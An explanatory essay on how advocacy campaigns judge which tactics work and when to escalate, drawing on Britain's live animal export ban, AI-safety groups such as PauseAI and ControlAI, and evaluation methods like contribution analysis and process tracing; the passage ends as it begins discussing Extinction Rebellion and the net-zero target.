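# How advocacy movements judge which tactics work and decide when to escalate

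## What campaigners have to decide, and why results are hard to credit

Advocacy movements are people and organisations acting together to change a law, a policy or the conduct of companies, using tactics such as petitions, lobbying meetings, marches and blockades. Most movements use several tactics at once, and every few months someone has to choose which to keep, which to drop and whether to try something harsher. Campaigners seldom know what effect their earlier tactics had, which makes it hard to choose well.

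Britain's ban on live animal exports is a fair example of why results are hard to credit. On 20 May 2024 it became illegal in principle to send cattle, sheep, goats, pigs or horses abroad from Great Britain for slaughter or fattening. In the UK Government's *Export of live animals banned* (2024), ministers credited a manifesto promise and Brexit, saying the ban would have been impossible without Brexit. The same press release quotes the head of the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, on more than 50 years of campaigning, and the head of World Horse Welfare on nearly a century. Compassion in World Farming's *A huge win* (2024) lists the charity's port protests, rallies, undercover investigations and petitions, and includes a Kent volunteer group's recollection of 29 years of demonstrations at the docks. FOUR PAWS UK's *We changed the law!* (2024) claims credit in its title. In *UK Live Exports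 Ban Is Now Law*, Allen (2024) claimed a smaller part for Animal Equality, which had joined demonstrations, written opinion pieces and talked to MPs. Residents of Brightlingsea, a small Essex port, had also blockaded the lorries for much of 1995 by sitting and lying in the road, and police made 598 arrests.

Nobody here need be lying. All of it happened, and then the ban came.

Some of this activity is easy to count. The *Animal Welfare (Livestock Exports) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2024), written by the environment department, Defra, record a 2017 petition with 100,752 signatures and another in 2023 with 95,000. The RSPCA speaks of millions of signatures over the years. Signatures are outputs, things that campaigners did or gathered, while outcomes are changes in what others believe, decide or do, such as a ferry company refusing livestock or a minister bringing in a bill. Commons Library's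 *Evaluating Advocacy and Social Change*, a guide for campaigners, warns that people who start from whatever they can measure tend to count actions and attendance without ever asking what changed.

To link an output to an outcome, campaigners have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had used the tactic. Attribution assigns a result, or a measured share of it, to one cause. *Advocacy evaluation measuring policy influence* (European Evaluation Society, 2022) treats attribution as a question of how much change an organisation's own effort produced. Contribution is the weaker claim that a cause helped, and the Commons Library guide says this is often the most campaigners can show.

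In the export case, even the law's effect is disputed, let alone the campaign's. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Livestock Exports) Bill* (2023), the environment secretary, Steve Barclay, told MPs that there had been no recorded exports to the EU for slaughter or fattening since January 2021. He expected the trade to resume at the first opportunity if Parliament did nothing. Philip Lymbery of Compassion in World Farming attributed the halt to missing border facilities, and said in Farmers Weekly's *What a live exports ban means for farmers* that the bill would "enshrine the status quo". Both can be right. If someone would soon have built the border posts, the ban keeps perhaps tens of thousands of sheep a year from being exported, judging by the roughly 44,000 that left in 2020. If nobody would have, the ban had little effect beyond changing the law.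 To judge whether they won, campaigners therefore have to estimate both whether the law would have passed without them and whether exports would have resumed without the law.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Many actors push for the same change at once, which makes it hard to divide the credit. Suppose the ban needed both Britain's exit from the EU, whose trade rules had prevented one, and a public that decades of campaigning had kept interested. Without either of these, the ban would have failed, so the counterfactual test assigns each 100 percent of the credit, for a total of 200 percent. Now suppose instead that lobbying by either of two charities would have been enough by itself. If one had not lobbied, the ban would still have passed, so each gets zero credit, even though their combined lobbying was decisive. Better data would not help in either case, because the counterfactuals alone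 do not settle how to divide the credit. Campaigners may still be able to show that they contributed, even when they cannot justify a percentage.

One group's protest can also benefit other groups. Insulate Britain, a British climate group, blocked major roads to demand home insulation. Most of the public disliked it, and the group announced that its direct action had not achieved its goals. Yet Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts that Social Change Lab, which studies protest, credits the blockades with greatly raising the profile of insulation. More moderate groups in the same field then won policy changes. It seems that groups can misjudge their own effect in either direction. A charity has reason to overstate its effect to please donors, and a group may understate its effect if it measures itself against its full demand.

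Delay also makes results hard to credit. The export campaigners petitioned, marched and sued for decades without getting a national ban, and anyone evaluating them in 2015 would have judged them a failure on that count. An essay on evaluating advocacy in the Stanford Social Innovation Review cites the sociologist Verta Taylor's finding that a cause can lie dormant for decades and still revive, provided someone keeps it going. The essay also asks funders to look well beyond the initial victory, since not all reforms last. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 looked momentous but was gradually undone over the following years. Animal campaigners have a new reason to consider this. Stubbs (2026), in *RSPCA: New EU deal could weaken planned animal welfare laws in UK*, reported the charity's "extreme disappointment" that a November 2026 agreement with the EU had put other promised farm-welfare reforms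 in doubt.

Even when a policy changes within months of a campaign action, the action may not be the cause. The government first put the export ban into a wider animal welfare bill in 2021, then dropped that bill in May 2023. In September campaigners delivered their petition, with 95,000 signatures, to the prime minister. By December a new bill dealing only with exports was before the Commons. The petition may have helped, but ministers also had a manifesto promise outstanding and an election due by January 2025. Defra gives the sequence of events but doesn't explain why the government changed its mind.

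Opponents also adapt. In 1994 several large ferry companies stopped carrying livestock. One of them, Stena Sealink, gave commercial reasons and mentioned thousands of letters from customers, but there had also been demonstrations at ferry terminals and a firebomb attack on its offices, so even this small decision is hard to attribute. Exporters then turned to operators that carried only animals and freight and had no holidaymakers to offend, which brought the trade to Brightlingsea. When daily protests made that port too expensive, exporters shipped from other small ports instead. Each tactic affected its immediate target, but live exports continued.

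Tactics become less effective for a similar reason. The Stanford Social Innovation Review essay cites flooding the US Congress with phone calls, which was a good way to signal mass support until everyone did it. If this is common, a tactic's past results are a poor guide to how well it will work next time.

Protest also tends to appear where support is already rising. Barclay told the Commons that calls for a ban grew louder after a 2012 incident at the port of Ramsgate, which ended in the killing of 42 sheep unfit to travel. News like that can bring protesters to the harbour and independently change an MP's mind. Places or years with many protests will then show more support for a ban than those with few, even if the protests had no effect. Rising support can also cause protest, since people are more likely to turn out when they think they can win. The Commons Library guide offers a partial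 remedy. Because support often jumps after a trigger event and then falls, it advises campaigners to compare the level after the fall with the level before the jump. This keeps them from mistaking a normal decline for defeat, but it doesn't separate the effect of the protest from that of the trigger.

Finally, nobody can rerun British history without the marches. The nearest substitute is to compare similar campaigns. The Stanford Social Innovation Review essay compares the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions. Both took many years and large sums, and both courted business. Health care reform became law in 2010, while the cap-and-trade bill never reached the Senate floor. According to the essay, the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". Two cases that differ in so many ways cannot establish that, but they are enough to show that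 a well-built campaign does not reliably succeed.

### AI-safety groups and the two games they play

Campaigners worried about advanced AI face the same difficulties with a much shorter track record. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023 (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). PauseAI wants to halt dangerous "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems, and the institute is now its largest single funder. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Two former PauseAI participants, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, launched Stop AI in 2024 to pursue civil disobedience (open, nonviolent law-breaking meant to change a law, policy or practice), which PauseAI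 rejects. ControlAI campaigns for limits on the most powerful systems and devotes much of its effort to briefing lawmakers, including more than 140 in the UK.

People in this field sort their work into an inside game and an outside game. The inside game means working with companies and officials, for example by taking a job at an AI developer, advising a minister or drafting a clause. The outside game means applying public pressure through means such as the press, open letters and protests. The two can overlap. A ControlAI meeting with an MP looks like inside work, but the group also publicises its briefings to build pressure on the government.

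Inside work came first, and its supporters can point to results. Transformer lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, but calls these gains fragile. By late 2025 President Trump had rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

Credit for inside work is especially hard to check because most of the work is private. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, a 2026 post, Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), puts the invisible share of the group's work at 70 percent, mostly memos and letters to a single policymaker. The post attributes several AI-policy results to insiders. A colleague objected that outside pressure might have created the conditions for those results. Charbel partly agreed that the doors had become easier to open, "but someone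 still had to walk through them." A commenter who works in the same French circles doubted that CeSIA had produced the results for which it claimed partial credit. The commenter also argued that bad private work goes uncorrected because it draws no criticism and has no visible failures. In response, Charbel fell back on narrow claims that outsiders can check, or soon will be able to, such as particular amendments to an international reporting scheme for AI developers. That seems the right response, though it leaves unsettled who deserves credit for the large results.

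In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its case but could not act without public support. If many legislators are in that position, the briefing and the public pressure are both necessary, and the calculation that gave 200 percent applies again. But this is weak evidence, because it is a single anecdote from an organisation whose whole offer is to build public support.

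### Where the next effort goes, and when to escalate

Campaigners have to choose tactics before historians can establish which ones worked. They routinely decide where to put the next weekend of volunteers' time or the next thousand pounds. That choice should depend on what a little more of a tactic would achieve, which may have little to do with what it has achieved in total. Petitions may well have helped to bring about the export ban, but after one with 100,752 signatures and another with 95,000, ministers might have learned nothing new from a third. Conversely, a tactic with no track record may be worth trying because repeated use has not weakened its effect.

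The Stanford Social Innovation Review essay advises people who cannot tell in advance what will work to back many groups and strategies, expect most to fail, and judge the whole portfolio over a long period. This is sensible advice for a foundation with dozens of grants, but much less useful to a volunteer group with one campaign and a dozen active members. PauseAI says it has spent about $600,000 in total since 2023, which is too little to fund many different strategies.

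The other decision is whether to escalate, which means moving to a tactic that puts a greater burden on participants, targets or bystanders than the one before. If protesters go from a petition to sitting down in front of a lorry, they risk arrest, the exporter may lose a sailing and the neighbours lose the use of the road. Campaigners can also hold steady or stop. Deciding whether to escalate takes different evidence from deciding whether to shift a few volunteers around. Campaigners have to estimate how much more the new tactic would achieve under present conditions than more of the old one, and weigh that against harms that fall partly on people who never agreed to bear them. A mistaken escalation is also harder to undo than a useless petition, because arrest records last and other groups in the same movement may lose sympathy.

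Whether the Brightlingsea blockade worked depends on the goal used to judge it. Ten months of protest closed the port to live animal exports, but the lorries went elsewhere. Even a larger protest could not have secured a national ban, because EU law prevented British ministers from imposing one.

The AI campaigner Michael Trazzi took part in a small, brief PauseAI protest, found it frustrating, and later spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He told Transformer that a one-day protest "is not how you pressure them" and that pressure takes coming back every day and being annoying. The disappointing protest was evidence for his first claim, but it didn't show whether the harder tactic moves a company any further.

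## Stating how a tactic is supposed to work

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a tactic is supposed to lead to the result its users want. Nearly every campaign group has one, but many are so vague that no outcome could count against them, such as "we raise awareness until politicians act". If politicians act, the group can credit awareness, and if they don't, it can conclude that awareness is still too low. A group with such a theory can't learn much from a failed campaign, including whether to repeat it.

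Campaigners can avoid this by writing down, before they start, who will make the decision, what decision they want, every step between their action and that decision, and what they should see if each step works, and by what date.

In one small campaign, PauseAI UK wanted to amend the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that the AI Security Institute would learn of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. The decision-maker is the minister in charge of the bill, because a government with a large majority rarely loses a vote on its own legislation. The campaigners want the minister to accept the amendment or write an equivalent clause. For that to happen, volunteers have to persuade an MP to table the amendment, some MPs from the governing Labour Party have to sign it, and the minister has to conclude that giving way is less trouble than refusing. The Labour MPs should sign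 before the Commons debates amendments, and the minister should concede before the bill leaves Parliament. If an MP tables the amendment but no Labour MP signs it, the campaigners know which step failed and that they might fix it by meeting Labour MPs, but not by holding a bigger conference.

A missed date does not refute the whole theory, since the date may have been a bad guess. But people who wrote the date down in advance have to admit that they are moving it, and after moving it three times they may start to doubt the step itself.

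### Routes to a decision, and when they are open

Campaigners can try to persuade the people who decide, as ControlAI does when it briefs an MP. They can also try to change public opinion and rely on politicians to follow it. Changing votes takes more, because someone may agree with a campaign and still choose a party for its position on tax or immigration. Before the 2024 general election Greenpeace UK collected 223,737 pledges from "climate voters", but its direct contact with candidates came to 10,315 emails, according to the campaigner lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

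A tactic that makes the target lose something by carrying on works differently, because the target doesn't have to agree with the campaigners. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) describes how Google employees staged walkouts over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI and drones in warfare, and Google then left the programme. Its executives may have thought the work was proper but not worth losing engineers over.

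Finally, campaigners can build an organisation now to use later. They can easily fool themselves about this route, because membership can grow for years without anybody making a decision. PauseAI argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it must be ready before a sudden political opening comes. It has built a rapid-response system and used it once, to send a broadcast when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos. Volunteers told PauseAI that the broadcast helped them understand and explain the news. A harder test would be to say in advance how many supporters should contact a politician within two weeks of the next such event, and then count how many do.

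One march can serve all of these purposes, so its organisers have good reason to say beforehand which one they intend. Otherwise, they can wait to see which measure improves and claim it was the goal.

Whether a tactic can work in a given way depends on who holds power and what the public already thinks. This view, which movement researchers call political mediation, is associated with the sociologist Edwin Amenta. It holds that a march's effect varies because it works through politicians and officials, who want and fear different things. Modest evidence of support may be enough when sympathetic people hold office, but the same march may achieve nothing when they don't, and campaigners may then have to threaten politicians' seats or wait for an election.

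The British campaigns that lgonza compares fit this view fairly well. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, for which about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. By then most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem. The People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on EU membership, began in 2011 and signed up 87 MPs in about a year, but 61 percent of the public had wanted a referendum before it started. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. The Conservatives lost heavily in that election, so we can't infer much about the network's tactics from the fall.

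Campaigners can also use political mediation as an excuse, because after any defeat they can say that conditions were wrong. A group can avoid this by naming the conditions before it starts. For example, it might write that its letter-writing drive will work only if at least one minister is already sympathetic, and then check whether one is.

### PauseAI's path to a treaty

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* starts from the race between AI developers. No company or country wants to stop alone, so PauseAI seeks an international halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. In the first of its two routes to a halt, the public learns of the danger and supports a halt, politicians come to feel responsible, some of them open treaty talks, and other countries join. PauseAI cites the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that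 damage the ozone layer. These treaties show that governments can ban a technology together, but neither required them to give up something they expected to decide economic and military power.

PauseAI expects protests to raise awareness, and says that even small ones get very good coverage because the subject is new. If so, coverage per protest should fall as the novelty wears off, which can be checked. To show that protests raise awareness as well as generate press articles, surveys would need to find that a larger share of people had heard of a proposed pause after the protests than before.

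The next step is odd, because PauseAI also writes that lack of public support is not the problem. Polls mostly support this. In a poll of 1,928 UK adults from late 2025, described in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89 percent agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Agreeing with a statement like that takes no effort, though. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action, but AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in rich democracies. PauseAI lacks people who care enough to act, and if so many people already agree, raising support from 80 to 85 percent will probably change little.

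Researchers have tested which messages produce such people, and the results are awkward for a group founded on extinction risk. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults (*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*). Participants read about AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study measured some behaviour as well as intentions. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest themes. Extinction came last in both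 studies, but their disagreement over jobs suggests that the ranking depends on the wording, the country or the month.

PauseAI has adapted by running a campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", that uses employment to introduce people to the larger danger. This adds a step to the chain, because people who join over jobs must then come to want a pause. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction risk than in other grievances about AI. PauseAI could check whether recruits come to want a pause by asking them what they want when they join and again six months later.

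Then politicians have to feel responsible. The MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI but wanted more public support, and the group concluded from meetings like that one that private concern counts for little until politicians can see and count it. That conclusion follows the movement researcher Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress the powerful by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. At an Australian volunteer's first meeting, a politician's aide claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although polls showed that most people were worried. So the number of constituents who write, and whether the politician then speaks or votes differently, would be better evidence for this step than any poll.

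Treaty talks themselves are easy to recognise, because a government proposes them. PauseAI now lists five conditions for a pause: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical framework ready for use, and the ability to exploit a triggering event. It works on the mandate, the political will and the event, and leaves the rest mostly to experts and policy organisations. The triggering event makes the theory hard to test. If a treaty needs a shock, years without treaty talks are not evidence against the theory until the shock comes. PauseAI has drawn up warning signs that the movement is going wrong, such as journalists describing it as Luddite or a violent faction attaching itself to the group. These would help it notice harm, but not whether the path to a treaty was failing.

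The second route goes through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that developers use to train AI, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three paused, the whole industry would pause, and it proposes to lobby them and the governments with leverage over them. This route has fewer steps, but any company that paused would have to give up most of its business. A halt in production would also take effect more slowly than PauseAI suggests, because developers could go on training models with the chips they already own.

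### PauseAI UK's first year

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, had been running the chapter largely alone, and its biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. Over roughly the next year, the chapter ran a conference in London and another in Brussels for PauseAI's global organisation, and published an open letter that 63 UK politicians signed. It also screened a documentary in Parliament, helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety, and co-organised a march of about 300 people past AI company offices in London. The chapter costs about £100,000 a year.

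These are outputs, and some are less impressive in detail. Two MPs and one member of the Lords came to the screening, along with four or five staffers. The February 2026 march was a joint event with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, and the organisers say each group brought about half the crowd. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the peak at 300 and reports Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day. Marchers often talked about data centres and water, or about AI taking artists' work. The turnout was an advance for a movement used to a few dozen people, but it does not measure how many people want a pause.

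There were also some outcomes in which the chapter can point to its own words. Three MPs, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, used the chapter's notes in their debate speeches. Mohamed later tabled one of its proposed amendments and asked for its help with questions to ministers. However, none of the three belonged to the governing party, which, on the political mediation view, limits what their support can achieve.

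The open letter may have had a larger effect. Its signatories accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and TIME reported that the company had not given the AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The order of events is consistent with PauseAI's theory, but it's also possible that the press coverage mattered and the signatures didn't, or that Google had already planned to give access.

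Miller also described protest attendance as doubling roughly every seven months. Taken literally, that predicted about 600 marchers by September 2026 and 1,200 by April 2027, which anyone could check. A critic put the number of people calling for a pause at four protests at about 20, 20, 40 and 150, which is hardly enough to establish a doubling time. Miller agreed and said the seven months was not meant as a specific number. The looser claim that protests are growing and the growth is speeding up is easier to defend and much harder to disprove.

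### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a plan needs five steps to work, and each has an 80 percent chance regardless of how the others turn out. Multiplying the five chances together gives about 33 percent, so the plan will probably fail even though each step is likely to work. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the plan's chance of success is about 3 percent.

Miller's critic made a calculation of this kind. In one of PauseAI UK's hopeful scenarios, protests keep doubling, an AI disaster short of extinction frightens the public, a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open treaty negotiations. The critic gave the growth trend a 50 percent chance, a big enough disaster 10 percent and a government response 10 percent, which multiply to 0.5 percent. Miller put the disaster at 30 percent and objected that a government would be fairly likely to act after one, so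 the two events could not be treated as independent. If "fairly likely" means 50 percent, the result is 7.5 percent. All of these inputs are guesses, but Miller was right about the method, because the probability of each step should be estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

Steps in politics are seldom independent, because the same events affect several of them. A disaster could raise awareness, bring out protesters and frighten ministers in the same week. If such a disaster has a 50 percent chance of happening, and each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of success with it and a 20 percent chance without it, then each step has a 50 percent chance overall. But all five succeed about 16 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if they were independent, because they tend to succeed together.

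Success in the early steps can also make the last ones harder. If a movement becomes large enough to worry AI companies, they may spend more on lobbying. Having a second route also helps less than it seems to, because PauseAI's treaty and its supply-chain halt both rely on governments willing to confront the industry. If that willingness is missing, both are likely to fail.

### ControlAI's briefings

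ControlAI's strategy depends less on crowds. *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes drafting policies against superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity, then informing everyone relevant in the democratic process and asking them to take a public position. Countries would pass national laws first and agree on a treaty later. With British legislators, the group starts with cold outreach and a briefing, then asks for a signature on a statement, a public comment, and finally action in Parliament.

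This sequence is useful because the group can count how many people reach each stage. In the sixteen months to 5 May 2026, with about three staff on the work, ControlAI held more than 160 meetings and gathered 125 signatures from members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures. About 48.5 percent of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The briefings led to 20 public statements on extinction risk, two Lords debates and an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, which Labour's Alex Sobel drafted with ControlAI's input and eleven MPs co-sponsored, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The big drop in numbers comes after people sign, and ControlAI would learn most by finding out why.

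lgonza and a co-author judge this record among the fastest and most efficient in recent British advocacy. They belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they say so. The speed is impressive for an issue that Parliament had barely discussed. But the comparison sets ControlAI's first sixteen months against averages over as long as forty years, and a campaign usually reaches the easiest recruits first. The commitment is also lighter than ControlAI's own aims. Signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems, whereas ControlAI wants to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence.

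Ministers make the decisions, but ControlAI concentrated on backbench MPs and peers. The paper found at least 530 documented ministerial meetings on AI policy with the industry between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI's theory therefore needs a step in which backbenchers influence ministers. The amendment was the first real test of that step, and the Commons had not yet considered it when the paper was written.

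ControlAI's British subscribers sent legislators more than 10,000 emails, which won perhaps five to ten signatures. This is evidence against emails as a way to recruit legislators, but PauseAI claims that they make it safer for an already sympathetic legislator to act. Testing that claim would require comparing what signatories do in constituencies that send many emails with what they do in constituencies that send few.

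### Whether activism costs insiders their access

Many people who work inside government or AI companies think that public campaigning would damage their own work. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the researcher and writer Anton Leicht warned that campaigners were "summoning spirits" they could not control. Leicht expects crude slogans to take over such a movement and bad proposals to confuse the policy debate, and also warned that serious organisations would risk being associated with "perceived crackpot protesters", as Transformer reported. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, feared that people who understood the subject poorly would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups.

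This is also a theory of change, but the change it describes is harmful. Officials see the protest, associate it with the experts who brief them, and begin to discount the experts. If that happens, policy organisations should find it harder to get meetings in the months after a prominent protest. PauseAI's own access is some evidence against the strongest version of this theory. Its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and eight MEPs attended its conference in the European Parliament. But these politicians chose to attend, and Leicht worries mostly about the effect on other organisations.

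A second objection is that someone more skilled will capture the movement. A commenter on PauseAI's post passed on the example of the US Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress set it up to protect the public from the railroads, but the railroads may have used it to suppress competition. AI companies could likewise form a sham self-regulation body and win an exemption from any ban. PauseAI's safeguards are a single clear demand, a charter that binds its chapters, and a brand licence it can withdraw. Another commenter replied that every attempt at regulation carries this risk. The first partly agreed but thought private negotiation has some natural protection that a public movement lacks.

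Activists answer that insider advocacy has a credibility problem too. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate campaigners learned decades ago not to let industry set the narrative. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks that many technical and policy people underestimate the public, though she finds their fear of polarisation more reasonable. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) studied how civil society is organising around AI risks through protest, education and advocacy. They found the response small, concentrated in the Global North, and divided between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. They judged that most advocacy was aimed at insiders and cut off from public energy, and called for more coordination and for funding decentralised public mobilisation.

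Their study describes a field, so it can show that few groups have tried mass mobilisation but not that it would work. Social Change Lab later said in its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that virtually no empirical research existed on mobilising people around AI governance. It proposed message experiments, a comparison with the movements around nuclear power, GM crops and biotechnology, and 20 to 30 interviews with movement leaders, funders and advocates.

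Much of this dispute depends on whether AI policy could stay out of public view without the activists, because insiders have most to lose from public attention if they could otherwise have avoided it. By the spring of 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres, mostly over water, power bills and noise. It therefore looks doubtful that AI policy can avoid public attention in the United States, whatever PauseAI does. This doesn't settle whether safety campaigners should join those groups or keep well away from them.

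## Tracing what one campaign contributed to one result

After a decision in a campaign's favour, its organisers usually want to know whether they helped cause it. Statistics are little help because there was only one decision, but an investigator can work out what traces each possible cause would have left and look for them.

The investigator first states the result exactly. "In June 2019 ministers replaced the legal target of an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050 with net zero by 2050" is specific enough to investigate because it has a date and a short list of people who decided it, whereas "Parliament began to take climate change seriously" is too vague. Next the investigator lists the rival explanations, including any the campaigners would dislike, and writes down what evidence each would have left if it were true. Only then does the investigator collect documents and interviews and decide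 how much they should change belief in each explanation.

The best witnesses know what happened and gain nothing by crediting the campaign. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, ranks well-informed rivals first, then officials who took part in the decision, then the campaign's own partners. Rivals come first because they have reason to play the campaign down. Officials are less reliable than they look. Much advocacy consists of private conversations, and *Refining advocacy assessment* (Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley, 2017) warns that either party may overstate or understate what a conversation achieved, so the investigator often can't tell which way an account is biased. A minister may not want to admit giving way to protesters, while an adviser who hopes to stay on good terms with a charity may exaggerate its influence.

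### Building the case

One of several methods evaluators use for this work is contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne developed. They start from the campaign's theory of change, gather the existing evidence for each step, and ask whether other explanations fit better. They write this up as a "performance story", look for more evidence where the story is weak, and revise it. If they can't strengthen it, they conclude that the present evidence doesn't support a plausible case that the campaign contributed. For results with shared causes, Mayne also proposed the idea of a "causal package", a set of causes that are each necessary and together sufficient. The evaluator then only has to show that the campaign was one of those causes. *Lost Causal* (Lynn, Stachowiak and Coffman, 2021) recommends this approach to charitable foundations.

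The weakness of contribution analysis is that two careful people can reach different conclusions from the same files. Itad (2018) reports the complaint that the method gives too little guidance on collecting and weighing evidence, so readers can't see why an evaluator called a contribution "significant" instead of "small".

In outcome harvesting, the evaluator collects changes that have already happened and works backwards to see whether the campaign contributed to them. This suits campaigns whose effects nobody could have predicted, such as a regulator adopting a group's wording when the group had only ever approached MPs. It can also be repeated during a campaign, and Humanity United, a foundation, does it twice a year for its peacebuilding work. But *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) points out that informants can only report the changes they know about.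 If most of the informants are campaigners, they will probably remember their successes better than the times they annoyed someone.

Process tracing has the firmest rules about evidence. The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* distinguishes evidence that evaluators "need to find" from evidence they would "love to find". Need-to-find evidence should almost certainly exist if a claim is true, so failing to find it after a thorough search counts heavily against the claim. Love-to-find evidence may not exist even if the claim is true, but if found, it is very hard to explain in any other way. Political scientists call the search for the first kind a hoop test and the second kind of evidence a smoking gun.

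The Bank's evaluators used both when they asked whether one of its reports had shaped a country's reforms. They needed to find at least some overlap between the report and the reforms. They hoped to find distinctive wording from the report in the final reform document, provided that nobody else had proposed anything similar. At first, a domestic think tank seemed to be the source of the ideas. The evaluators then compared successive drafts and found that many of the ideas were missing from the think tank's earlier papers but appeared in the Bank's early drafts and then in the think tank's later report. This is good evidence, but the evaluators never managed to interview the national officials involved, and they worked for the Bank, whose influence they were assessing.

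Oxfam's health campaign in Ghana got a more mixed evaluation. The campaign criticised the national health insurance scheme and called for free universal care. The evaluator, Gavin Stedman-Bryce, interviewed 21 people and studied 50 documents. As Naeve and colleagues recount, he found strong evidence that the campaign's main report had led the authorities to revise exaggerated figures for the scheme, despite a backlash from politicians. However, he found no detectable effect on support for the larger goal of free universal care before the next election, and his willingness to report this to Oxfam, his client, makes the positive finding more credible.

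None of these methods gives a campaign's share of the credit as a percentage. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* says the method can show how and why a cause had an effect but cannot estimate the net effect. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* likewise aims to increase confidence that a programme had an impact, not to measure it.

### How far one memo should move belief

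A hypothetical case shows how confidence should change with evidence. Suppose a campaign demanded a ban and a minister later announced one. Before looking at the files, an investigator puts the chance that the campaign mattered at 30 percent. The investigator then finds an internal memo that cites the campaign as a reason to act. The chance that someone would write such a memo was 40 percent if the campaign mattered and 2 percent if it didn't, since an official might still cite the campaign to justify a decision already made.

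Now imagine 1,000 cases like this one. The campaign mattered in 300 of them, and 40 percent of those, or 120, produced a memo. It didn't matter in the other 700, and 2 percent of those, or 14, produced a memo anyway. Of the 134 cases with a memo, the campaign mattered in 120, which is about 90 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

0.30 × 0.40 / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02) = 0.12 / 0.134 ≈ 0.90

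This result depends mostly on the 2 percent figure. If officials mention campaigns in their memos so routinely that the chance of finding a mention is 20 percent even when the campaign did nothing, the same discovery raises belief only from 30 to 46 percent. Campaigners who find their name in a government file therefore need to know how often campaigns that lost also appear in such files.

If the investigator searches all the files and finds no memo, belief should fall only to about 21 percent, because most campaigns that mattered wouldn't have left one. If the department refuses to open its files, the investigator has learned very little. TASO's *Process tracing* advises investigators to limit their confidence when evidence is unavailable and to revise their explanation when evidence contradicts it. A second memo that copies the first adds almost nothing, and neither does a second colleague's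 account if the two agreed on their story before the interview.

Because all the inputs are guesses, the World Bank evaluators prefer phrases such as "very probably" in a final report unless someone can quantify the chances meaningfully. The arithmetic is still worth doing in private, because the investigator has to ask how likely the evidence would be if the campaign had achieved nothing, a question proud campaigners tend to skip.

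### Extinction Rebellion and the net-zero target

Extinction Rebellion (XR) is a British climate group that used mass civil disobedience until 2023, when it gave up public disruption as its main tactic. Its first protests, in October and November 2018, drew about 1,000 and 5,000 people, and it held much larger ones in London in April 2019. It wanted the government to declare a climate emergency, reach net zero by 2025 and set up a citizens' assembly. The House of Commons declared an emergency on 1 May 2019, and net zero by 2050 became law on 27 June.

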